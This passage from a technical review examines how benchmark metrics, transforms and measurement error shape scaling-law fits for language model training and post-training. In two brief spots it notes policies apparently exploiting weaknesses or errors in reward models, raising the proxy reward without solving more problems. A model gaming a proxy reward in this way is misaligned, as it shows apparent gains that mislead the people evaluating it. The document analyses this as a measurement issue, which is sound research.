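In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues modelled the logit of this percentile as a function of model size and release date. In the latest period, size had a larger effect on the MATH problems (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (0.47). The order reverses in percentage points. At 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit was 94% on MATH and 52% on MMLU-Pro, and at those levels the same small proportional increase in size adds nearly three times as many points on MMLU-Pro. A claim that size "matters more" for one of them is therefore incomplete without the scale. Apparent interactions between training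 choices also depend on the scale, and a transform can remove them.

The logit transform also lets researchers compare two benchmarks without knowing each model's compute. If both scores follow sigmoids in log compute that run from 0 to 100%, both logits are linear in log compute, and therefore linear in each other. Zhang and colleagues used this to check whether models released after the 2025 AIME problems did better on them than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This method assumes that both benchmarks have that floor and ceiling, so if scores on one level off at 90%, the relationship between the logits is no longer linear near the top.

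### Latent scores from many benchmarks

A single benchmark has a limited useful range, and no transform can separate two models that both score 100%. A latent score combines results from many benchmarks into an estimate of an underlying ability that nobody measures directly.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced this approach to scaling fits in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

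Within a model family, the main combination rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but only 0.13 in OPT, an older family. Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on other tasks by passing a weighted sum of the combinations through a sigmoid. They assume that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but that the same abilities lead to the same results in every family.

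A weighted average of bounded scores is itself bounded, so this latent score must also flatten once models approach the top of every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided that limit by placing models and benchmarks on one open-ended scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If there is only one benchmark, with D_b = 0 and α_b = 1, C_m is the logit of the score. When there are many benchmarks, each model's capability estimate depends most on those where the model scores near 50%.

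Ho and colleagues fitted this formula by least squares to 1,324 untransformed scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. As an outside check, they used the fitted capability scores to predict METR's time horizons. A linear fit to the log of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85 with capability as the predictor, compared with 0.75 with the logit of GPQA Diamond scores.

The research organization Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings. Taking the best result favours models tested in more settings, because each additional test is another chance of a lucky score.

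The fixed values are necessary because the formula doesn't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. A gain of 10 index points is therefore half the gap between the two reference models, and it doesn't translate directly into tasks solved.

Even with those values fixed, whether the trend is straight depends on the choice of sigmoid. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the scale of a latent factor is arbitrary. If a researcher replaces C_m with exp(C_m) and adjusts the formula to match, every predicted score stays the same, but a steady rise in capability becomes an accelerating one. *Position* (2025) similarly notes that in item response theory, the educational testing method behind these models, the assumed formula defines the ability parameter, which is not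 the same as measured accuracy.

Ho and colleagues list further limitations of their method. It uses benchmark averages rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence. New benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero provide little information, and the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. The formula also does not account for faulty questions, which lower the highest achievable score.

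The assumption that matters most for post-training is that one number can describe a model. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test of recognizing places from images. A post-training run can specialize a single model in the same way, as when Tan and colleagues' mathematics training left programming scores almost unchanged.

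Suppose training raises the logits of two mathematics benchmarks by 1 and doesn't change those of six others. If all eight have the same slope and mid-range scores, the latent score rises by about 0.25. If the team tests the early checkpoints on all eight but the last one only on mathematics, the measured gain is closer to 1. A team fitting a curve to latent scores should therefore run every checkpoint on the same benchmarks, keep the difficulties and slopes fixed, and plot the individual benchmarks alongside the combined score.

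## How the metric can create or hide a trend

The way a metric turns answers into scores can create a jump or a plateau in a scaling curve that looks like an effect of training. The table lists four ways this can happen.

| Mechanism | What the curve suggests | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: only a completely correct answer earns credit | A sudden new ability | The jump disappears when the same answers earn partial credit |
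| Floor: scores can't fall below zero or the chance level | No early progress | Scores stay at the floor until a larger test or a finer metric separates them |
| Ceiling: scores can't rise above 100% | Diminishing returns | Gains in percentage points shrink near the top, while the logit keeps rising steadily |
| Average: one number covers several groups | No progress | The total is flat, but groups of problems move in opposite directions |

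### Thresholds and sudden abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and the change could not be predicted from the small models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from the metric.

They start with the loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose it follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

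loss = (N / c)^(−a)

The probability of getting a token right is then p = exp(−loss). If an answer has L tokens, the metric requires all of them to be right, and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L · (N / c)^(−a))

A metric that instead counts wrong tokens has an expected value of about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for five models.

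| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 5-token answers fully correct | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |
| Wrong tokens per 5-token answer | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of 20-token answers fully correct | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Wrong tokens per 20-token answer | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, while the share of correct 20-token answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. But the table exaggerates the jump, because equal steps in accuracy per token require larger and larger increases in model size. With a = 0.5, raising accuracy per token from 50% to 60% requires a model 1.8 times as large, while raising it from 80% to 90% requires one 4.5 times as large.

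In this formula, a longer answer shifts the rise in accuracy to larger models without making it steeper. Multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as replacing c with c · L^(1/a), which moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis. With a = 0.5, a model must be 25 times as large to reach the same accuracy on an answer five times as long. The rise looks sudden largely because accuracy stays near zero across a wide range of smaller models and because studies test few model sizes.

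Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four available sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For answers with four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn an output into the right answer, the improvement was smooth.

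Multiple-choice tests can create a sharper jump. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 45% on every two-option question, it always picks the wrong option and scores zero. At 55%, it scores 100%. In a real benchmark, different questions cross the threshold at different points, which smooths the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks use those two metrics. Google's LaMDA models provide more direct evidence, because their jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a continuous score.

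Partial credit can also mislead. If the correct sum is 5000, an answer of 4999 has four wrong digits, while 9000 has only one. A model could lower its edit distance by learning how long the answer should be, without learning to add. Smooth progress on this metric therefore doesn't prove smooth progress in arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent, and they don't claim that genuine emergent abilities are impossible.

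### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that persisted when they changed the metric. They pre-trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and plotted scores on twelve tests against pre-training loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which cover exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

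Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam tests, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. They argue that this early improvement doesn't show knowledge of the answers, because a model can reach a Brier score of 0.75 on four-option questions by giving every option 25%. For example, a model that puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75 while its accuracy stays at 25%, so a continuous metric can create a trend too.

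The disagreement is partly about what the flat stretch means, because a model that knows the answer but hasn't learned to respond with an option's letter would also stay near 25%. Du and colleagues didn't test a continuous metric on the two mathematics tests, so their evidence against the metric explanation comes only from multiple-choice questions.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) offers a third explanation, based on differences between training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, with runs in one able to add the longer numbers and runs in the other mostly failing. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model of each size can see a jump the first time a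 run lands in the successful cluster.

Suppose that successful runs score 80%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success at five sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 8% to 72%, even though no run scores between zero and 80%. A smooth curve through the averages can forecast the average accurately and still be at least 8 points off for every individual run.

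The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer. A single bad token still affects this metric more than it would affect an average over tokens. In a second experiment, they reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mix was MMLU, one cluster of runs scored near zero and the other scored at least 25%. The lower cluster hadn't learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so this split mostly reflects whether a run had learned the test's format. The runs also formed more than one cluster when measured by MMLU loss (p < 0.001), but not when measured by ordinary training loss.

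The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out only some jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of accuracy thresholds but reports abrupt changes in continuous measures of a model's internal behaviour.

Most of this evidence comes from pre-training or small models, and none of these experiments varied the amount of reinforcement learning. They still support two checks when a post-training fit shows a jump. Rescoring the stored answers with partial credit can show whether a scoring threshold created the jump, and repeating the run with new seeds can show whether it was luck.

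### Floors in the test and in the reward

The 20-token answers in the earlier table also show how a floor hides progress. On a test with 500 problems, the model with 70% accuracy per token should solve 0.4 problems on average and score zero about two times in three. The models with 50% and 60% almost always score zero. A researcher would then see three equal scores, although the number of wrong tokens per answer fell from ten to six. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above zero.

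In reinforcement learning, a floor can also stop the policy from learning. If the training reward is 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 otherwise, a policy that never succeeds gets 0 for every answer, so it has nothing to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares this sparse reward with a dense one on a mathematics task. A policy based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially showed the target behaviour in 3.9% of cases. It exceeded 85% with the dense reward but did not learn the behaviour with the sparse one. A fine-tuned version that started at 26.6% learned it with either reward.

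The difference between the policies trained with the two rewards is real, because the same final test measured both. Plotting a different metric wouldn't have improved the policy trained with the sparse reward. Dense rewards don't always work either. In the same study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with one started at 0.3% and reached only 7%.

A flat stretch at the start of a curve can mean that the test isn't detecting progress or that the policy isn't making any. Partial credit on the stored answers and pass@k both help to distinguish the two. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a model's pass@k on the training problems before reinforcement learning predicted how much the model would gain from it. If a policy solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts, 64 attempts have a 27% chance of including a success that training can reinforce, whereas a policy that never solves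 the problem gets no such signal.

### Ceilings and the size of a gain

As with win rates, the same improvement adds fewer percentage points to a pass rate near its ceiling. If training adds one logit to the pass rates of a weaker and a stronger model, it multiplies each model's odds of success by about 2.7, but a stronger model near 100% gains fewer points than a weaker one near 50%.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
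|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before training | 26.9% | 88.1% |
| Pass rate after training | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23.1 | 7.2 |
| Increase in correct answers | 86% | 8% |
| Share of errors removed | 32% | 60% |
| Gain in logits | 1 | 1 |

The weaker model gains more than three times as many points, while the stronger one removes nearly twice the share of its errors. Their gains are equal on the logit scale. All three comparisons are correct, but they suit different purposes. The gain in points shows how many more tasks each model will complete, while the share of errors removed may matter more to someone who pays to fix every failure. The logit scale gives a fair comparison of the training itself only if there is reason to believe that training multiplies the odds.

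The choice of metric matters for the claim that larger models gain less from post-training, because researchers often measure those gains in percentage points. Hou and colleagues trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (science questions) fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. They call this inverse scaling.

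A different scale could reverse this result only if the largest policy started with a high score. The 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 32.3%, removed 6.5% of its errors and gained about 0.2 logits. The 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points. It would have had to start at about 71% for that gain to remove the same share of errors, or at about 88% to match the gain in logits. Both starting scores seem high for a 2024 model on this mix of tests, so a ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy gained less gold reward.

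*LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a Polish-language benchmark, provides a less certain example. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, raised accuracy by 3.45 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.82 points for Llama 3 70B. But it removed a larger share of the larger model's errors if that model's original error rate was less than 53% of the smaller model's.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports pass@20 on 500 mathematics problems for two models with 3 billion parameters. Instruction tuning raised the score of a Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%, and that of a SmolLM model from 72.0% to 86.2%. The Llama model gained 2.7 times as many percentage points. However, tuning removed similar shares of the two models' errors, 54% for Llama and 51% for SmolLM. In logits, the gains were 1.6 and 0.9. The Llama model improved more on all three scales, but its lead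 was largest in percentage points.

Measuring gains in percentage points can also make larger models seem to gain more. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that models with 7 billion parameters learned faster than models with 1.5 or 3 billion, and that the gaps in success rate widened during training. Low starting scores can produce this pattern. If two models start at 5% and 12.5% and each gains 1.94 logits, they end at 27% and 50%, so the gap grows from 7.5 points to 23. A researcher who compares gains between model sizes should report the scores before and after training so that readers can check the result on other scales.

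### Differences that no transform removes

A monotone transform, such as the logit, changes the spacing between scores but keeps their order. If training helps both models and the stronger one stays ahead throughout, some monotone transform makes their gains equal. In the one-logit example, the stronger model's scores all lie above the weaker one's, so stretching the upper part of the scale is enough to equalize the gains.

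Two kinds of difference between models remain under every monotone transform of the metric. In the first, training raises one model's score and lowers the other's, and no such transform can make a gain equal to a loss. In the second, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one. Suppose the weaker model rises from 40% to 80% while the stronger one rises from 50% to 70%. The weaker model's gain is larger under any monotone transform because its range contains the stronger model's. In both cases, the researcher must first check that the difference in direction or the change in order is larger than the noise.

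The first kind has appeared in post-training studies. *Technical Report* (2025), which describes training models to write the programming language Q, found that reinforcement learning typically lowered the pass rate of its smallest, 1.5-billion-parameter model but improved larger models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports the opposite pattern for instruction tuning in some comparisons. On GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, small models improved slightly, while most medium and large models got worse.

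| Model | Pass@20 of the base model | Pass@20 of the tuned model | Change in points | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 95.4% | 91.5% | −3.9 | −0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97.1% | 95.8% | −1.3 | −0.38 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.9% | 95.8% | −2.1 | −0.71 |

The losses appear on both scales, but their order differs, with Llama losing the most points and Kimi the most logits. No monotone transform can turn a loss into a gain. A different metric could, because pass@1 isn't a transform of pass@20, and one can rise while the other falls.

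Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing models over the same range of scores. Suppose a small policy needs 400 GPU-hours to rise from 40% to 50%, and a large one needs 100. Any monotone transform gives both policies the same new start and end values, so the large policy still covers the range in a quarter of the compute. The comparison can still depend on whether the horizontal axis shows training steps or compute. A larger policy may need fewer steps but more compute in total, because each step uses more compute in a larger model.

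A monotone transform of the metric also leaves the timing of a peak unchanged. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were trained against a proxy that reasons before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest gold rating but peaked at about step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded run. The study can't show why the largest policy declined first, but a plausible reason is that it was better at exploiting the proxy's weaknesses.

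### Averages that cancel out

An average can stay flat while the scores it summarizes change. If training raises the pass rate on half the problems from 40% to 55% and lowers it on the other half from 30% to 15%, the average is 35% before and after. No transform of the average can recover the two trends.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest that some abilities appear suddenly because opposing trends on easy and hard questions at first cancel out in the average score. They sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and compared 56 models with different amounts of pre-training compute. On the hardest questions, scores first fell with compute and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and then rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out until both groups improved together, when the average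 climbed sharply. Wu and Lo report similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-Bench tasks.

One hard question asks which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct answer. A model that learns physics before it learns to notice the negation can get worse at such questions for a while.

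The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions could have produced part of the pattern. They measured difficulty by the scores of models below the jump, and those scores also appear in the curves. If some of these models guessed a question right by luck, it was more likely to land in an easy group and raise that group's curve at their level of compute. Larger models weren't used in the sorting, so their scores wouldn't get the same boost, and the curve would dip. The opposite would happen in the hard groups. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would reduce this effect.

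Wu and Lo also used the groups for forecasting. They fitted separate polynomials to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two forecasts, and converted the result to accuracy. On three datasets, this method predicted the sharp rise better than a sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy. But they had located the rise by hand before choosing which models to fit, and a real forecaster wouldn't know where it begins.

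Averaging over training runs can cause the same confusion. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which mean accuracy fell as models grew. Mean accuracy among successful runs kept rising, but fewer runs succeeded.

Post-training studies often average scores across benchmarks. When Hou and colleagues increased the number of sampled answers per training prompt from 4 to 16 in one setting, the average over five benchmarks rose only from 53.5% to 53.6%. GSM8K and LiveCodeBench each rose by 0.7 points, while MMLU fell by 1.0. The results have no error margins, so these differences may be noise, but the average would have hidden them even if they were real.

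### Several metrics on the same runs

Studies that apply several metrics to the same trained models give the clearest evidence of a metric's influence. The table lists cases where the choice of metric changes the direction of a trend, the ranking of the runs, or the point where progress seems to stop.

| Study | Metrics | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Training reward; MATH and LiveCodeBench scores | Saturation: the reward kept rising after the benchmark scores had nearly levelled off |
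| Hou and colleagues | Reasoning benchmarks; AlignBench, a test of general chat quality | Ranking: the larger reward model did better on reasoning, the smaller one on AlignBench |
| Hou and colleagues | GSM8K; MMLU | Direction: in one run, GSM8K rose from 85.3% to 87.2% while MMLU fell from 71.4% to 69.4% |
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | Score before training; gain from reinforcement learning | Ranking: the 4-billion-parameter model started higher than the 1-billion-parameter model but did not gain more |
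| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Highest gold rating; how long the rating kept rising | Ranking: the 8-billion-parameter policy came first on the former and last on the latter |

A ceiling probably didn't cause the first disagreement. In Hou and colleagues' final results, the 9-billion-parameter policies scored 51% to 54% on MATH and 21% to 25% on LiveCodeBench, so both scores had plenty of room to rise. The researchers suspect errors in the reward model, which would let the policy raise its reward without solving more problems. A fit to the training reward would have predicted further progress that didn't appear on the benchmarks.

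A ceiling does account for some of the differences between benchmarks. With the larger reward model and four answers per prompt, MATH accuracy rose from 48.2% to 53.5% and GSM8K accuracy from 85.3% to 86.5%. The gain on MATH is more than four times as large in points, but training removed similar shares of the errors, 10% on MATH and 8% on GSM8K. Comparing only the point gains would make training look much less effective on GSM8K's grade-school problems than it was.

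The disagreement over reward models arises instead because reasoning benchmarks and chat tests measure different abilities. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference data. If so, it would be better for training on mathematics and worse for training on chat, and rescaling the scores would not make either reward model the best for both.

A model can score high after reinforcement learning without gaining much from it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, increasing the model's size to 4 billion parameters mainly raised its score before reinforcement learning, whereas adding mathematics text to the 1-billion-parameter model's pre-training data increased the gain from reinforcement learning. A developer choosing a model to deploy needs the final score, while someone deciding whether more reinforcement learning is worthwhile needs the gain.

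## Testing a fit before relying on it

A forecast from a scaling fit can fail because the measured points were wrong or because the policy stops following the curve beyond the last point. A researcher can estimate the errors in the points by repeating the measurements, but needs results left out of the fit to test whether the curve holds beyond the measured points.

### Errors in a measured pass rate

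A pass rate would come out differently if the policy answered the same problems again, and also if the researcher had chosen other problems of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the combined variance for n problems with K answers each:

variance = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is the variance of the true success rates across problems, and V_within is the average variance of single answers to the same problem. Suppose V_between is 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4) and V_within is 0.09. With 16 answers per problem, the standard errors are as follows.

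| Test | Error from sampling answers | Error from choosing problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems | √(0.09 / 16,000) = 0.2 points | 0.4 / √1,000 = 1.3 points |
| 30 AIME problems | √(0.09 / 480) = 1.4 points | 0.4 / √30 = 7.3 points |

Sampling more answers reduces only the first error. On AIME, sampling 64 answers per problem instead of 16 would halve that error to 0.7 points, but the total error would fall only from 7.4 to 7.3 points.

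When a fixed model is evaluated repeatedly, its scores vary about as much as the formula predicts. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 AIME problems with 32 answers each, where the formula gives 1.0. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) splits 128 answers per AIME problem into 16 sets of 8 and reports standard deviations between sets of about 2 to 6 points for pass@1 and pass@8. The formula gives 1.9 for pass@1. With one answer per problem, the formula gives 5.5, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that AIME scores in that setting varied by up to 15 points across 20 random seeds.

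For the trend within one run, sampling error matters more than the error from the choice of problems, because the choice of problems mostly shifts the whole curve. It also affects the trend a little, since training raises the solve rate more on some problems than on others. If these gains have a standard deviation of 0.2 across problems, the choice of problems adds an error of 0.6 points to the measured gain on 1,000 problems, and 3.7 points on 30. Both errors apply in full to a claim about general ability, such as "this policy solves 60% of competition problems".

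Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a smooth curve doesn't show how much error comes from the choice of problems, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones. Using the same problems does make it easier to detect a difference between models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using their scores on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of problems showed no meaningful difference. Comparing the runs problem by problem put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

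Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a policy answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. The sampling error disappears, but V_between, the variance in success rates between questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, where the total error was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

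The formula also assumes that problems are independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each written in ten languages. When Miller corrected for these groups, the standard error for MGSM grew by a factor of 1.9. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it tripled. A post-training benchmark with several variants of each problem needs the same correction.

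### Variation between runs and between checkpoints

Two runs with the same settings can end at different scores if they use different random seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds, which change the order of the data and the initial values of some weights. The model always gave its most likely answer to a fixed set of questions, so any difference in score came from training. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually report.

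*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a much smaller spread, 0.3 points over three runs, but three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. If the 0.3 is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.2 to 1.9 points. A researcher therefore can't use the seed error from another study and has to repeat at least some runs. Small runs are the easiest to repeat, but their spread may not match that of a large run.

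Checkpoints from a single run don't replace repeated runs, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. A run that drifts above its usual trend therefore tends to stay there for a while. Khatri and colleagues had only about 75 checkpoints for the fit to their longest run. If the deviations of neighbouring checkpoints from the trend have a correlation of 0.8, fading steadily with distance, 75 checkpoints fix the average height of the curve about as precisely as 8 independent measurements would. An error estimate that treats the checkpoints as independent would then be a third of the correct size. Averaging consecutive checkpoints, as Wang did, reduces the sampling noise but doesn't remove this drift.

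### A prediction test over twice the compute

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid and log-linear laws on the two Qwen3-14B runs whose coverage they had measured, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted both laws to the scores through step 200, then continued the runs to step 350 and compared the new scores with the fitted curves. Because answers grew longer during training, the 75% increase in steps nearly doubled the total GPU-hours.

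Unlike Khatri and colleagues, they tested the forecasts on public benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench for programming and ACPBench for planning. They fixed R₀ at the starting model's measured score, gave every later checkpoint equal weight and capped the asymptote A at 1. The table shows the fits through step 200.

| Training data | Benchmark | R², log-sigmoid | R², log-linear | A, fitted to GPU-hours | A, fitted to steps |
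|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 0.942 | 0.920 | 0.262 | 0.259 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 0.881 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| Both | MATH500 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Both | AIME 2024 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
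| Both | AIME 2025 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.358 | 0.362 |
| Both | LiveCodeBench | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.485 | 0.380 |
| Both | ACPBench | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.762 | 0.740 |

*(The R² values are for the fits to GPU-hours.)*

Cheng and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 "on average" for both laws. This seems to describe the fit to the average score across benchmarks, since no single benchmark reached 0.99. Averaging smooths out noise in the individual curves, so a good fit to the average doesn't mean each benchmark is predictable.

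After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run with both subjects levelled off, and the log-linear forecast was too high by a growing margin. The log-sigmoid forecast was closer for that run on MATH500, AIME, ACPBench and the average score. In both runs, forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning. Each training mixture had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference between them.

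R² would have been a poor guide to which law would forecast better. In the mathematics run, the log-sigmoid law had the higher R² on four of the five benchmarks, but later results followed the log-linear law more closely. On ACPBench in the other run, the log-linear law had the higher R², but the log-sigmoid law made the better forecast.

The two fitted laws differ little before the extra compute. For the mathematics run on AIME 2024, they give pass rates of about 33.6% and 34.4% at 4,200 GPU-hours, near the end of the fitting range, and 34.9% and 38.3% at twice that compute. On MATH500, they forecast 90% and 89% at twice the compute, so results on that benchmark could hardly distinguish the two laws even then.

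Some of the fitted asymptotes are uninformative. In the mathematics run, LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 29.4% to 35.3% by step 200, but the fit put the asymptote at its upper limit of 100% and the halfway point beyond a million GPU-hours. In the other run, changing the horizontal axis from GPU-hours to steps moved the LiveCodeBench asymptote from 48.5% to 38.0%. If the logarithm of GPU-hours were exactly linear in the logarithm of steps, the asymptote would be the same on both axes. The relation was only approximately linear, and the small deviations shifted the asymptote by 10.5 points.

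### Why R² cannot choose between the laws

Cheng and colleagues argue that both laws are local approximations to the same process. They reuse their two-step model of strategy choice and execution, and consider a stage of training in which the policy already executes strategies as well as it ever will, so further training changes only u, the probability of choosing a valid one. With one training problem and a negligible penalty on KL divergence,

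du/dC = κ · [u(1 − u)]²

where κ is a constant and C is the compute used since that stage began. Learning is slow when valid strategies are rare, because the policy seldom earns a reward, and slow again when nearly all its choices are valid, because little is left to correct. Integrating gives

κC = H(u) − H(p), where H(u) = (2u − 1) / (u(1 − u)) + 2 · log(u / (1 − u))

and p is the value of u at the start of the stage.

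The resulting curve is neither log-sigmoid nor log-linear. But if u rises only from a to b during the fitting period, Cheng and colleagues prove that either law can match the policy's benchmark score with an error of at most a constant times (b − a)². Halving the range cuts this error bound to about a quarter. Both laws should therefore fit well over a short range, regardless of which one forecasts better.

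Suppose u starts at 10% and the fit covers its rise from 30% to 60%. A straight line in log C can then stay within 1.4 points of the true curve. That gap is no larger than the sampling error on 30 AIME problems with 16 answers each, so it would be hard to tell from the measurements that the line is wrong.

The proven bounds are looser than this. The paper's main text puts them below 1% for ranges up to 30 points wide, but in an appendix example where u rises from 65% to 95%, they are 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid law and 1.75 points for the log-linear law. The proofs also assume a single training problem that helps with every problem on the benchmark. They explain why both laws can fit, but don't predict the coefficients of a real run or the compute at which either law will fail.

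Another weakness of R² is that it depends on how far the score rises as well as on how closely the curve follows it. If the typical error around the curve is 1 point and the scores are spread evenly over a rise of 20 points, R² is about 0.97. If they rise by only 5 points, the same error gives an R² of about 0.52. This may partly explain LiveCodeBench's low R² values in the mathematics run, where its score rose by only 6 points. The typical error in percentage points, measured on later checkpoints, is more useful than R² for forecasting.

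### A procedure for testing a fit

Before training begins, the researcher should write down the outcome metric, the rule for selecting checkpoints and the range of compute to fit. Otherwise they can easily try several combinations and keep the one with the neatest curve or the most welcome forecast. A written plan exposes such selection. The range of compute alone can determine the result, as it did for Khatri and colleagues' power law.

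Researchers should hold the largest runs out of the fit and use them to test it, because a curve can pass close to the fitted points and still extrapolate badly. The test is stricter if the researcher commits to the formula before seeing the new results, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n. It must also extend far enough beyond the fitted points for the candidate laws' predictions to differ by more than the measurement error. On AIME 2024, the forecasts for the mathematics run differed by less than a point at the end of the fitting range, so holding out only the last few checkpoints in that range would have done little to distinguish the laws.

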